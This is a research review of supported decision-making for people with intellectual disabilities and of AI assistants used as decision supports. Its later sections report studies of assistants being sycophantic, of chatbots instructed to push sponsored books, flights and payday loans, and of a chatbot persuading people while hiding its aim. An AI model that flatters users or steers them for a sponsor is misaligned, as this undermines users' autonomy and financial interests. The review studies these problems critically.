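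*Help Me to Decide* (Gudelytė, Ruškus and McCrea, 2024) draws on six months of field notes from a Lithuanian day programme for 26 adults with intellectual disabilities. L'Arche, which runs communities for people with and without such disabilities, provided the programme. The researchers report that participants became more expressive, learned to debate options, and took part in decisions by the organisation and the municipality. Debating in meetings is easier to observe than feeling confident. But the researchers also conclude that a respectful organisation and lasting relationships are essential, so the same method might achieve much less in an understaffed care home.

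*Self-Advocate and Family Member Experiences With Supported Decision Making* (Dean, Hagiwara et al., 2024) reports on five focus groups with a total of 27 adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities and 16 family members. Both the adults with disabilities and the family members described turning to people they trusted, using technology, and building on decisions the person with a disability had made when younger. These findings are useful for designing support, but they do not show whether anyone made more decisions than before.

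Many people already use support before anyone calls it supported decision-making. When Hyseni and colleagues first asked their participants how they made decisions, 64 per cent said they consulted supporters about important ones, 24 per cent generally decided alone, and 12 per cent said they needed someone else to decide. In an emergency, almost all wanted a psychiatrist or other doctor to decide, with supporters there to help them ask questions and stay calm. If a study measured success only by how many decisions people made themselves, a doctor's decision in an emergency would count as a failure even when the patient had wanted the doctor to decide.

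Comparisons between people with and without guardians are hard to interpret. Pell and Mulkern cite American survey data on adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities who use public services. Those without a guardian were more likely to have a job alongside people without disabilities, to have friends beyond family and staff, and to have a say in where they lived. Guardianship may have caused some of these differences, but courts may also be more likely to appoint guardians for people with more severe disabilities. In the same surveys, 8 per cent of these adults had guardians in Louisiana and 84 per cent in Missouri. Disability alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so comparing similar people in the two states could help separate the effects of guardianship from those of disability.

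Casey, Trayer and colleagues (2023) provide the broadest view in *Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making in the lives of adults*. They searched five databases and included 81 papers on everyday decisions by adults with intellectual disabilities. Sixty-nine were purely qualitative, and only eleven used or directly mentioned supported decision-making. People generally wanted both to decide and to have help, and they valued supporters who knew them well. Many also felt that others underestimated them or pressed them towards particular choices. In one study of retired older adults, many said they had stopped work because their carers asked them to.

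### How supporters steer

*Providing support for decision making to adults with intellectual disability* draws on interviews and focus groups with eleven parents and twelve support workers in Victoria, Australia. The parents tended to have a vision of their son's or daughter's future and let it guide how they helped with decisions. One said the family had presented information "in such a way that we knew what decision she would make".

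Another couple's daughter wanted to go to Bali. They knew that she disliked heat, animals, spicy food and beaches, so they told her about the monkey forest, the elephants, the spicy meals and the beach, and she decided not to go. What they told her may have been true, and it may have saved her from a miserable holiday. A different mother, whose 32-year-old daughter was engaged to a man of 50, suggested that the two wait to marry until her daughter turned 50.

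The workers in the same study tried to be neutral but found it difficult. One noticed that a man they supported had switched to drinking the same coffee as the worker. Workers also overrode people's wishes when they saw a serious risk, partly because they feared being held responsible later. Parents did too. One mother insisted that her daughter have a pacemaker battery replaced, after the daughter refused because the appointment clashed with a barbecue at work. Few people would have wanted the mother to give way, but an adult without a disability would have been free to miss the appointment.

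*Realising 'will, preferences and rights'* discusses six of 77 pairs in a larger Australian study. Each pair was an adult with an intellectual disability or brain injury and their supporter. One supporter, Samuel, wanted Robert to change his personal trainer. Samuel said he did not want to impose the decision, "but I want him to think that it's his". He added that he let Robert make some choices that Samuel himself disagreed with. By contrast, another supporter, Marion, suggested that Justin spend his birthday money on a laptop he needed for a course, instead of waiting for his mother to buy him one at Christmas. Justin was delighted and said he had not thought of it.

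Supporters sometimes take over because they are exhausted, rather than because they think they know best. Nicole's husband, Frank, had a brain injury and needed to talk through a decision for a week or more. This wore her out, so she began making some of the less serious decisions for him. She said they were not usually a matter of life or death, but Frank might have judged their importance differently.

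Interviews miss steering that supporters do not notice or prefer not to mention, so studies of actual conversations are especially useful. Casey and colleagues describe work by Antaki and his co-researchers on how support staff talk to the people they assist. Staff often ignored suggestions, led people towards a particular answer, or offered a choice while already carrying out one of the options.

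The term "supported decision-making" is also an unreliable guide to what happens in practice. Casey and colleagues summarise a survey by Ledger and others of parents and staff who said they had used this approach to help people decide about contraception, which found that the person concerned rarely had the final say.

Some kinds of steering may help. Casey and colleagues cite research in which parents narrowed the options or drew attention to one of them, which made people more comfortable and kept them from being overwhelmed. Demic, van den Breemer and colleagues (2024), in *Care and choice architecture*, draw on interviews with relatives in Norway to argue that support sometimes requires relatives to arrange choices carefully, provided they care about the person and focus on that person's preferences.

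In another study, a Canadian support worker kept taking a reluctant client swimming because a doctor had advised it and she expected the client to come to enjoy it, and the client did. That outcome counts in the worker's favour, but it can't be the only test, because a supporter could then justify any amount of pressure by predicting that the person would be pleased later.

The Massachusetts pilot contains subtler examples. One supporter, a shared living provider, said she offered a woman only good choices and let her pick among them. Another said the supporters did not coerce a woman about food, and that they planned to reward her for losing weight. Pell and Mulkern mention an adult who had asked for help controlling her appetite. If this was the same woman, the rewards were part of a plan she had chosen.

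The table applies two of the models of undue influence that Craigie compares, the UN Committee's and her own. The test in her model, discursive control, is whether a supporter brought in unrelated reasons or cut short the discussion.

| What the supporter did | Threat, deception or manipulation | Discursive control |
|---|---|---|
| Described Bali by what the daughter would dislike | Possibly manipulation | Undue if she heard about nothing else |
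| Proposed a wedding date 18 years away | Possibly manipulation | Undue if it ended the discussion |
| Wanted Robert to believe that the decision was his own | Probably manipulation | Depends on which arguments Samuel used |
| Suggested spending birthday money on a laptop | No | Not undue |
| Offered rewards for losing weight | No | Undue, unless she had asked for them |
| Showed only the options the supporter thought good | Deception if the supporter hid the others | Undue if other realistic options existed |

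The uncertain entries show what researchers would need to ask. Nobody interviewed the daughter in the study that describes the Bali holiday, so we do not know why she wanted to go or whether she knew what else she could have done there.

### Training without a trial result

If supporters steer people without meaning to, training might help. Casey and colleagues describe the La Trobe framework, an Australian method that has seven steps:

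1. Know the person.
2. Identify and describe the decision.
3. Understand the person's will and preferences.
4. Refine the decision to take account of constraints.
5. Consider whether it needs a formal process.
6. Reach the decision and any others that depend on it.
7. Carry it out, and find an advocate if necessary.

Parents who took a course based on the framework said they had become more systematic, more aware of their unconscious influence and more willing to involve other people. In an earlier study, parents described trying to make sure their children reached the "right" decision. The difference is encouraging, but parents who have just learned not to steer their children's decisions may also be more reluctant to admit doing so.

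A randomised trial would be more convincing, particularly if researchers also observed conversations and interviewed the people receiving support. The study of 77 pairs includes a randomised test of the La Trobe training, but that test's results do not appear to have been published. The published interviews with Samuel, Nicole and the others took place before the training.

### Whether formal safeguards make a difference

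In the Massachusetts pilot, the signed agreements hardly affected how people made decisions. Only twelve of the 72 decisions involved outsiders such as doctors, bankers or employers, and these outsiders acted on what the person wanted without asking for proof of the arrangement. Someone showed an agreement only once, at a motor vehicle office, where an official accepted it as proof of address. Several of the nine adults had no copy of their own. The pilot therefore provides little evidence for the ACLU's argument that a formal agreement makes banks and doctors more willing to deal with disabled people, though supporters usually came along and could speak up if there was a difficulty.

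One woman used her right to dismiss a supporter after she moved house, replacing her former shared living provider with the new one. But only six of the nine could name somebody they would tell if they wanted a change. Asked about replacing a relative, one answered, "Sometimes, but not now, cuz we're family." A person may understand the right to dismiss a supporter and still find it hard to use against a mother or sister.

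Monitoring was weak. Care managers or nurses visited every month, but not all the care managers asked about decision-making, and one said she was not really monitoring it. Another was responsible for five of the nine adults and was also a supporter to three of them, so she was partly monitoring herself. Pell and Mulkern found no abuse, neglect or financial exploitation resulting from the arrangement. Because no serious problem emerged, the pilot could not show whether the usual procedures would have dealt with one.

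Many participants believed that having several supporters made exploitation less likely. One supporter explained that if somebody claimed a woman wanted to sell her van, two other supporters could check with her. This is a sensible reason to choose more than one supporter, but the evaluation did not compare people who had one with people who had several. Staff at the law firm worried that a group of supporters might decide a question among themselves and present the person with the result, but the evaluators found no sign of this.

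Evidence from guardianship suggests that legal duties can have little effect. Florida requires guardians to help people gain experience making decisions, review whether they still need a guardian, and report to the court every year. Pell and Mulkern cite a 2014 study that found no examples in Florida of people with intellectual or developmental disabilities getting their rights back. These duties apply to guardians and not to supporters, but Ireland's law on co-decision-making also requires annual reports to an official.

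Rules can also get in the way of good support, though Casey and colleagues reported that residents of care homes with inclusive policies were more likely to say that staff listened to them. In other studies, safeguarding procedures and paperwork made it harder for staff to help people decide, and some residents knew that staff could be disciplined for breaking a house rule. A resident who likes a support worker may avoid asking for anything that could get the worker into trouble.

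An independent ally may do more than a form to protect people from undue influence. Casey and colleagues describe a young Belgian woman with an intellectual disability who was pressured to have a hysterectomy because others feared she would become pregnant. A paid advocate helped her resist. In another study, people who were encouraged to voice disagreement with staff felt more able to speak up for themselves. One case and a few interviews do not prove that advocates reduce undue influence, but a trial could test the idea. It could offer some people regular private conversations with an independent advocate, then check whether they disagreed with their supporters more often and whether the disagreement changed what happened.

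### Who took part, and who spoke for them

The pilots mostly attracted people whose supporters already liked the idea. In Massachusetts, the organisers accepted only adults whose families and other supporters backed the arrangement, and any guardian had to consent. Someone like Amy's husband, who spoke for her and kept her in bed without a wheelchair, would have been very unlikely to volunteer. The average person would therefore probably gain less than the pilots' participants did. Supporters in the pilots may also have steered decisions less often than other supporters do, because they knew about the ideals of supported decision-making and had agreed to have their work examined.

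Nine of the 31 people whom Hyseni and colleagues recruited did not complete all four sessions. People who found support unhelpful, or whose supporter lost interest, may have been more likely to leave. If so, the later interviews would make the plans look better than they were.

Supporters are unreliable sources on their own influence, because they may be unaware of it or embarrassed to admit it. Yet several studies interviewed only supporters, including the Australian study of parents and workers and *They must get to know the individual very well*, which compared 16 family and 16 volunteer supporters in Israel. In these interviews, admissions of influence are more credible than denials. Samuel, for example, has little reason to invent his admission that he wants Robert to think a decision is Robert's own. A supporter's claim that she never influences anyone needs to be checked with the person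 she supports.

Researchers learn less from interviewing the supported person if the supporter is in the room. Hyseni and colleagues invited the main supporter to three of the four interviews, including the later ones about how satisfied the person was with the support. Some decisions about money and relationships directly affected the supporter, who was often a partner or close relative. Pell and Mulkern did better by interviewing disabled adults and supporters separately, though care managers arranged all the meetings. They had also hoped to ask outsiders what they had seen, but lacked contact details for most of them and had privacy concerns.

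People may not answer frankly even in private. Katrina, a mother in the study of 77 pairs, did not want her daughter Svetlana to see a doctor alone because, she said, Svetlana gave whatever answers she thought people wanted. Katrina may have been making an excuse to stay in control, but if she was right, Svetlana would do the same with an interviewer. Observing what happens when Svetlana turns down a suggestion would be more reliable than asking her whether she feels free to.

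Many evaluators also depended on organisations with a stake in the results. The Massachusetts law firm hired the institute that evaluated its pilot. Minnesota's human services department commissioned the evaluation of programmes it had funded, and that evaluation relied on the programmes' data and interviews with their staff. *My life, my decision* (2015), Westwood Spice's evaluation of a pilot in New South Wales, was also commissioned by government. The South American review's lead author belonged to an organisation that had helped run the Peruvian project. The findings may still be true, and both Pell and Mulkern and the South American review report many weaknesses. But an independent team would have had less reason to judge a pilot by whether participants liked it.

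The people over whom the legal dispute is fiercest are largely absent from these studies. None of the three South American pilots included anyone with higher support needs, and all nine adults in Massachusetts communicated mainly by speech. Casey and colleagues found that people with more severe intellectual disabilities were underrepresented and rarely took an active part even in studies that included them. Four papers described how staff and relatives inferred preferences from body language and from repeated interest in particular foods, activities and people. Inferring these preferences is easier than learning whether someone would accept a feeding tube, and the pilots offer no evidence on how well supporters make that kind of decision.

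## Digital tools and language models used as decision supports

Nicole, one of the Australian supporters, began making some of her husband's decisions because talking each one through wore her out. A computer program could go over the same question with him every evening without tiring anyone, and it could help people who have no supporter at all. Researchers were already building such programs before language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions in conversation. Pennsylvania ODP's *AI Companions*, state guidance for people with intellectual disabilities and their carers, supports technology that helps people make decisions but warns that companion chatbots can raise difficult privacy, emotional and safety problems.

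### A tablet tool for deciding about a drug trial

*Supporting informed clinical trial decisions* (McCormack, Wylie and colleagues, 2019) tested a tablet program for people with fragile X syndrome, the best-known inherited cause of intellectual disability. Participants had to decide whether to join a hypothetical trial of a new medicine, with a consent form that the researchers based on a real one.

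The program split the form into six parts, including the trial's purpose, its risks and the right to leave. An animated figure talked the person through them. The person then sorted reasons for and against joining and took a quiz. In the comparison group, a researcher followed a script to go through the main points of a paper form aloud. Everyone had also received the paper form by post.

The researchers randomly assigned 111 people and analysed results for 89 of them, aged 12 to 40. Forty-four used the tablet and 45 did not. More than a third had IQ scores above the range for intellectual disability, because fragile X affects people very differently. The team had already excluded people with the lowest scores and people whose behaviour would have made taking part too hard.

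The tablet made no measurable difference for participants as a whole. Its users scored 74.4 out of 100 for understanding the trial, and the comparison group scored 75.1. The two groups were also similar in how well they understood what the trial would mean for them, how many consequences they could name, and how often they agreed to join.

The result was slightly better among the 66 participants with an IQ of 52 or more. Tablet users scored 86.3 for understanding, against 80.8 for the others, but the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for sex, IQ, memory and other characteristics (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence, since they tested several outcomes in two overlapping groups and this was the only overall score to show an effect. The gains were mostly on concrete facts. Nearly all the tablet users knew at the first attempt that they would have to give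 a urine sample, compared with 72 per cent of the others. With or without a tablet, only about 60 per cent could say at the first attempt why some people would get a fake pill.

The overall result is less discouraging than it looks, because the comparison group also had help, from a person who read to them. The program may have done about as well as that person, but the trial was too small to establish this, since it could reliably detect only a fairly large difference.

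The trial by McCormack and colleagues gives little reason to accept their suggestion that, beyond some level of disability, people may not benefit from support and must rely on someone else to decide. It tested one program in one visit, and someone who learns nothing from an animated figure may still learn from a sister who knows how to explain things to him. The study's consent procedure also shows how hard it can be for disabled adults to get the chance to decide. The university's ethics board considered the men decisionally impaired, so their parents signed the consent forms and the men gave only their "assent".

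Other tools help with decisions that take longer. *Technologies to support self-determination for people with intellectual disability and ASD* (Laronze, Landuran and N'Kaoua, 2025) describes a French program called "It's my life! I choose it". Users first do exercises on what a choice is, then answer questions about their past and present, and the program helps them work out which values matter most to them. They then make plans for housing, work, relationships and leisure. Adults with Down syndrome made fuller plans after using it than before, and reported higher self-esteem and less worry. The study had no comparison group, so these improvements might have come from the attention participants received.

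The same team adapted a home system with sensors, reminders and simplified email for people with intellectual disabilities. Over six months, people who had the system improved more on average in household skills and in how self-determined they felt than a control group who played games on a tablet. This is a better study design, although the researchers were evaluating a system they had adapted. The system also has a front-door sensor that records when someone goes out, so a person who moves away from his parents to gain some independence has reason to ask who can see the data.

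### A language model in the consent process

The tablet program gave everyone the same explanation. A language model can answer the question a particular patient has, in her own language and at any hour. Allen and colleagues propose using one to help patients decide about medical treatment, as a form of the scaffolding that Wilkinson and Levy describe. Their procedure has four phases:

1. The doctor and patient discuss her goals and values, and the doctor introduces the system.
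2. The patient talks to a clinically validated language model whenever she likes, asking questions and working out what matters to her.
3. The model writes a report for the doctor on her questions, her concerns and anything she may have misunderstood.
4. The doctor reads the report, talks to her about whatever is still unclear, and confirms her consent.

A woman considering heart surgery might ask a language model whether she will be able to drive afterwards, because she thought the question too trivial for the surgeon. If she says independence matters most to her, the model could prompt her to consider whether she would accept a riskier operation to avoid months of needing care. It could also put the surgeon's explanation into plain words for her daughter, including only the details the woman chooses to share.

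This is a philosophical proposal, and the paper does not test it. Much of the paper discusses how the system could make patients less autonomous. Patients might click through the conversation as they do with a website's terms and conditions, so Allen and colleagues would break the information into smaller pieces and check that patients had understood each one. They also want a clear way to hand the patient over to a human, because a text-only system might miss signs of distress.

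They also consider automation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to a computer's recommendations. They reply that it is unclear whether patients voice their concerns more readily to human doctors, and that some may speak more freely to a machine. More people might even refuse treatment, because they would not be disappointing someone in the room. The system should also keep reminding patients that it is not an authority and ask for their own views.

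People often discover what they value by making a choice, so a model's questions may shape those values. If the model asks how many extra years a patient wants before it asks about pain, the order may suggest that length of life comes first. The proposed remedy is to offer several ways of weighing the options and leave the patient room to make up her mind. That would help a patient who can compare different approaches, but someone who finds two options confusing may be more confused by several ways of weighing them.

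Another danger is that a company could design the system to favour profitable treatments. Allen and colleagues point out that doctors also have conflicts of interest, and that even small gifts from drug companies can affect what they prescribe. They call for disclosure of commercial ties, independent audits, and a separation between the developer's finances and the hospital's. They think language models have an advantage here, because auditors can systematically check how a model presents survival rates or which follow-up questions it asks. They have a point, since an auditor can come close to presenting a model with the same patient a thousand times with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a surgeon. But such an audit finds patterns over many conversations and may not reveal what went wrong in one of them.

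The last objection is that patients and doctors might lose skills they no longer practise, as drivers who rely on satellite navigation may forget how to find their way. The paper compares this to Socrates' complaint, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, that writing would weaken people's memories. Writing turned out to do more good than harm, and the paper suggests that some loss of skill could be acceptable here too if decisions improve overall. The comparison is less reassuring for people whose families and services have always decided for them, because they may never have developed the skill and need practice in disagreeing with whoever is helping.

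### How to tell help from steering

An obvious way to find out whether a language model steers patients is to compare the choices of people who used it with the choices of people who did not. Allen and colleagues explain why this would not settle the matter. If the model helps patients understand their options, their choices should change. They therefore suggest judging the process by five measures:

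- whether the choice fits values the patient expressed earlier;
- whether she would still make it on reconsidering;
- whether she remembers the important facts;
- whether she feels that the decision was hers;
- whether she can explain it in terms of her own values.

A skilfully steered patient could do well on most of these measures. If Samuel had fully convinced Robert that changing his trainer was Robert's own idea, Robert would have felt that the decision was his, and he would have given his reasons and stood by them. The first measure is the most useful, provided somebody recorded the patient's values before the model could influence them. The doctor could do this in the first phase of the proposed procedure.

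The report to the doctor could disadvantage disabled patients. It is meant to flag signs that a patient does not understand, is under pressure or lacks the capacity to consent. A flag about pressure might help a patient by leading the doctor to see her without her husband. But if a woman with an intellectual disability asks the same question four times, the report might add doubts about her capacity to her medical record. If she knew this could happen, she might stop asking, and the system would lose one of its main advantages over a busy surgeon, which is that patients can repeat their questions.

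### An agent that speaks for a patient

Patients in this procedure still give their own consent. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) explored whether a language model could represent people who can no longer decide for themselves. They built a prototype called ACPAgent for advance care planning, in which people say what treatment they would want in case they become unable to choose. Fifteen people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, tried it in four workshops. Most had personal or family experience of serious illness, and six could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them.

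Each participant told the program which activities and goals mattered to them and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then read five descriptions of a patient in worsening health, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in disagreement. Each time, they said whether they would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart stopped. After answering, they saw what the agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, would have decided for them and why. They said whether they agreed, and their comments went into the agent's instructions for the next round.

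The agent recommended what the person had just chosen in 56 of 75 cases, or about 75 per cent. In nine of the other 19 cases, the person accepted the agent's recommendation even though it was the opposite of their original choice. These nine cases raised the overall rate of agreement with the agent to 86.7 per cent (65 of 75).

Sim and colleagues suggest that the agent's reasoning helped people examine their own views. One participant said it gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling". Another felt that the agent had been training her, rather than the other way round. The reasoning may have helped some participants see that resuscitation did not fit the goals they had listed. The researchers, who had described the agent as personalised to each participant, acknowledge that participants may also have deferred to its fluent explanation. To separate these effects, someone would need to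 ask participants again a week later, without showing them the agent's answer.

The agent matched people's choices 75 per cent of the time, whereas human proxies get patients' wishes wrong about a third of the time, according to research the paper cites. But the agent had an easier task, because it was predicting choices that people had made minutes earlier, after they had told it their goals. A human proxy may be a daughter who has to recall a conversation from ten years ago while her father is dying.

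Participants imagined several roles for the agent and often moved between them as they talked. Sim and colleagues sort these roles into four types and favour a fifth, the advocate, as a middle course.

| Role | What the agent would do | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Ask questions and help people work out their priorities | The person |
| Educational tool | Let people rehearse difficult situations | Nobody, because the answers have no effect |
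| Proxy with human sign-off | Represent the person and recommend a decision | A doctor or relative |
| Legal proxy | Decide, or uphold earlier wishes against objections | The agent |
| Advocate | Repeat or argue for the person's wishes | Still to be settled between the agent, the family and doctors |

The first two roles are forms of support. A legal proxy would count as a substitute under Barclay's test whenever it had to weigh the options itself, even if it tried to follow the person's values. Some participants still wanted one. One woman said she would trust the agent more than relatives who "want you to live no matter what", or a doctor who she believed was legally required to attempt resuscitation. Another participant thought a decision about life support was too painful to leave to a "bot".

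A third participant's experience shows what an advocate could do. His mother had said that she wanted a quiet death, but in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor the wrong thing. An agent that repeated her words might have prevented this, but so might a recording or a note in her file. A language model would add more in a situation she had never discussed, but its output would then be a guess about what she wanted. Anyone relying on it would need to know which statements were hers and which were the model's inferences. Sim and colleagues similarly recommend that such systems make clear what they cannot determine, limit who can change the recorded wishes, and keep a log of the reasons for major changes.

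Participants also disagreed about whether the agent should change as they changed. One woman liked the idea of a "buddy" that would stay with her through life, but preferred the stability of a fixed legal document. Another said her confidence would depend on how often, how thoroughly and how recently she had tested the agent. That condition is sensible, but she could no longer test the agent after losing the ability to decide, which is when it would start to represent her.

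### Support settings for ordinary websites

People now make many everyday decisions on shopping, banking and social media sites, where a supporter usually has no recognised role. A disabled person who wants help may have to hand over a password, which gives the helper complete control of the account. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has begun to look at alternatives. Its *For Review* (2026) announced four research drafts in February, including one on voice systems and conversational interfaces and one on supported decision-making online.

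W3C's *Cognitive Accessibility Research Modules* (2026), which covers supported decision-making, is an early draft. Neither W3C nor its members have endorsed it, and websites have no duty to follow its proposals, which are suggestions for further work.

The draft's main idea is that users should choose how much access a helper gets. Daniel might let his sister see his account and get alerts about risky activity, but not change anything. Another user might want a helper who only gives advice, one who can cancel purchases, or one who must approve them before they go through. Users could also ask for help with some matters and keep others private. In one example, someone wants help with grocery shopping but doesn't want the helper to know about buying cigarettes.

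The settings that let a helper cancel or block a purchase are close to substituted decision-making. They remain a form of support if the user chose them and can switch them off. But a man with bipolar disorder may set a spending limit because he expects to want to remove it during a manic episode. The draft suggests limits of this kind without saying whether he should be able to lift them immediately. Advance directives raise the same difficulty, and a website is less able than a psychiatrist to distinguish mania from a change of mind.

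In a draft, W3C warns websites not to assume that helpers are honest or put the user first. A helper may also pressure someone into a purchase and feel justified. W3C gives the example of an elderly man who buys perfume for his aide, which some people might consider a sign of misuse. It proposes that sites regularly ask users whether they still want the support and are free from coercion. It also proposes that sites message the user when a transaction has gone through or a helper has blocked one, and ask the user to confirm it. If a site cannot provide such protection, W3C says it may be better not to offer supported decision-making.

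Reconfirmation would stop a helper who acts without the user's knowledge, but it would do much less to stop one who is sitting next to her or holding her phone. Amy's husband did not allow her a mobile phone, so he could have answered every message himself. Frequent requests also stop being useful if people approve them without reading them, and according to the draft, constant requests for consent can burden helpers.

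Another proposal would have users show that they understand what they are agreeing to, for example by answering a question about whether they can leave a contract at any time. Requiring this of every customer could catch common misunderstandings about contracts. But if a shop required it only of people who had switched on support features, it would be giving them a functional test of capacity.

The draft also suggests ways for disabled people to take part in the consortium's work. In one example, the group home where Fred lives becomes his official representative and his name stays out of publications, which could protect him from online abuse. But laws in British Columbia and Ireland generally bar care-home staff from becoming formal supporters, because they may have interests of their own. The home's interests could conflict with Fred's if, for instance, he wanted to tell the consortium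 that it restricts his internet access.

### How language models portray people with intellectual disabilities

A language model's responses may also reflect assumptions about disability. To look for such assumptions, Coffey, Krahn and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Bias in LLM-based Chat AI Toward People with Intellectual Disabilities*, asked five widely used models to write 25,000 short stories about everyday situations such as crossing a street, going to a shop or working at a job. Half the stories were about people with intellectual disabilities and half about people with no stated diagnosis, according to Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate*. The researchers then used GPT-4-Turbo, one of the five models, to compare the two sets.

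All five models tended to portray people with intellectual disabilities as childlike, dependent and in need of supervision. The characters had less say in decisions and were often younger, even when the request gave no age. Many stories treated them as inspiring for doing ordinary things. Special Olympics led the study with Oregon State University, and its summary, *Is AI Fair?* (2026), says that a paternalistic tone was in some cases more than 100 times as likely.

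Part of the difference could be realistic, since people with intellectual disabilities use more help on average and stories about them might therefore include more supporters. That would not explain why the characters were younger or why the tone toward them was paternalistic so much more often. A more serious limitation is that GPT-4-Turbo had written some of the stories it judged. It might have missed some kinds of bias because it had the same biases, or labeled any story that mentioned a helper as paternalistic. Newer models have also replaced it and may write differently.

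The study suggests how the same models might give disabled users worse advice, although it is about fiction and does not show that they do. A woman who tells an assistant that she has an intellectual disability, so that it will use plainer words, could also receive fewer options, more warnings and repeated suggestions to ask her carer. She could not know what it would have told someone else. As in the conversation about Bali, every sentence could be true and kindly meant, and the advice could still narrow her choices.

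Researchers could test this by sending models the same questions about moving house, borrowing money or ending a relationship, with and without a mention of intellectual disability. They could count the options in each answer and how often the answers include advice to let someone else decide. People with intellectual disabilities should help assess the answers, since they are better placed than GPT-4-Turbo to judge when simple language is condescending.

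## What the safeguards against undue influence suggest for AI assistants

A woman who mentions her intellectual disability to an AI assistant, like any other user, cannot see what it would have told someone else. An AI assistant, a system built on a language model that advises users or acts for them, may omit an option because of a stereotype, an advertiser's payment or a tendency to agree with the user, and its answer can look the same in each case. Disability law faces a similar problem with supporters, whose influence is mostly private and often well-meant.

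### How assistants affect ordinary decisions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude is an assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. The researchers looked for exchanges that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" rather than disempowerment because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does afterwards.

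Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

The assistant seldom had to pressure anyone. The risk of false beliefs came mostly from sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. Models rarely made things up. People asked whether a partner was manipulating them and got a verdict. They asked what to write to an ex-partner and sent the answer word for word. They also commonly handed over decisions about money. Some people later regretted a message they sent and wrote, "it wasn't me".

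This is nearly the reverse of what Samuel did when he wanted Robert to think that changing trainers was Robert's own idea. Samuel quietly pressed his own view, whereas a sycophantic assistant repeats the user's view with more confidence. A rule against pressure would miss most of these conversations. Asking users whether they liked the help would miss them too, because users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general.

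The figures are rough because the scale has only four levels, and the classifier was tested on whether it came within one level of a human rater's score, which it did more than 95 per cent of the time. The study also covers only one company's product and treats each conversation separately, so it cannot detect whether someone hands over slightly more of their decisions every month. Sharma and colleagues add that deferring to an assistant is not harmful in itself, and defenders of supported decision-making say much the same about relying on other people.

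### When somebody pays for the recommendation

Commercial influence is easier to measure, because researchers can choose in advance which products a model should favour. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, in which a fifth of the books had been randomly marked as sponsored. People who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top chose a sponsored book 22.4 per cent of the time, hardly more than chance. When a chatbot showed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, the figure was 26.8 per cent, not a significant increase. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, it rose to 61.2 per cent.

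Telling people about the sponsorship made little difference. With a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5 per cent still chose a promoted book, and the drop was small enough to be due to chance. A chatbot told to hide its purpose persuaded fewer people, 40.7 per cent, but only 14.6 per cent noticed any bias. The stakes were low, and people might be more careful with their savings, but most people know less about pensions than frequent readers know about books.

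In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads are labeled and separate from the answer, and that they do not influence it. If that is true, the ads resemble the books that the chatbot in the experiment merely showed first. The persuasion in that experiment came from the conversation itself, so keeping payment out of the answer probably protects users much more than the label does.

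Advertising in AI assistants is growing quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion and more than a billion weekly ChatGPT users. The ad system chooses ads based on the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, earlier ones. *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes OpenAI's test of "Sponsored Agents", which let someone who clicks on an ad talk to an agent sponsored by a business. Google also puts ads in its AI answers, as Southern (2026) reports in *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*.

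A business can also bias the answer itself. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined how language models handle conflicts between a user's interests and a sponsor's. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models, ten of which anyone can download. Each model played the assistant on a flight-booking site and received instructions that mentioned the site's sponsors. It could recommend a sponsored flight or one on a similar schedule for about half the price. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time.

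In another test, the user described money troubles, and the instructions told the model to promote payday lenders, which make short, very expensive loans. The ten models did so in 958 of 1,000 replies, and two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. The researchers counted any reply that mentioned a lender or a payday loan, which could include warnings, but a check of 30 replies suggested that wrongly counted warnings were rare.

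Assistants are also starting to buy things. IPA's *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar* cites an estimate that AI agents will help with $944 billion of consumer spending this year and $3.35 trillion by 2030. Those figures come from the advertising industry, which has reasons to favour large forecasts. Some advertising now reaches the agent instead of the person, through the outside tools the agent uses. *Ads for Agents* (2026) sets out to measure this practice.

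### The safeguards one at a time

Neither Article 12(4) nor paragraph 29 of General Comment No. 1 mentions AI assistants, so what their safeguards would require of one is an inference, as the table's column headings indicate. The rows on justification and contesting draw on the non-domination account.

| Safeguard | What it would require (inference) | What exists now | What seems to be missing (inference) |
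|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of supporter | The user picks the assistant and knows who instructs it | Competing assistants, some without ads | A plain account of the instructions a business has added |
| No conflict of interest | Payments do not affect advice, or the user gets a second source | OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of answers | A way for outsiders to check such promises |
| Justification in the user's own terms | Reasons start from what the user has said matters | Models that explain their recommendations fluently | Evidence that the stated reasons are the ones that counted |
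| Room to contest | A pause before anything hard to undo, and a human to appeal to | Users can argue or ask for a comparison | Comparisons that appear without the user having to ask |
| Periodic reconfirmation | Permissions lapse unless the user renews them | W3C's draft proposals, written mainly for human helpers | An equivalent for assistants |
| Independent review | Outsiders regularly test the system people actually use | Academic experiments and one provider's study of its own traffic | Guaranteed access for auditors |
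| Third-party challenge | Relatives, advocates and banks can question the provider's conduct | Ad settings and feedback for the user | Somewhere to complain on another person's behalf |
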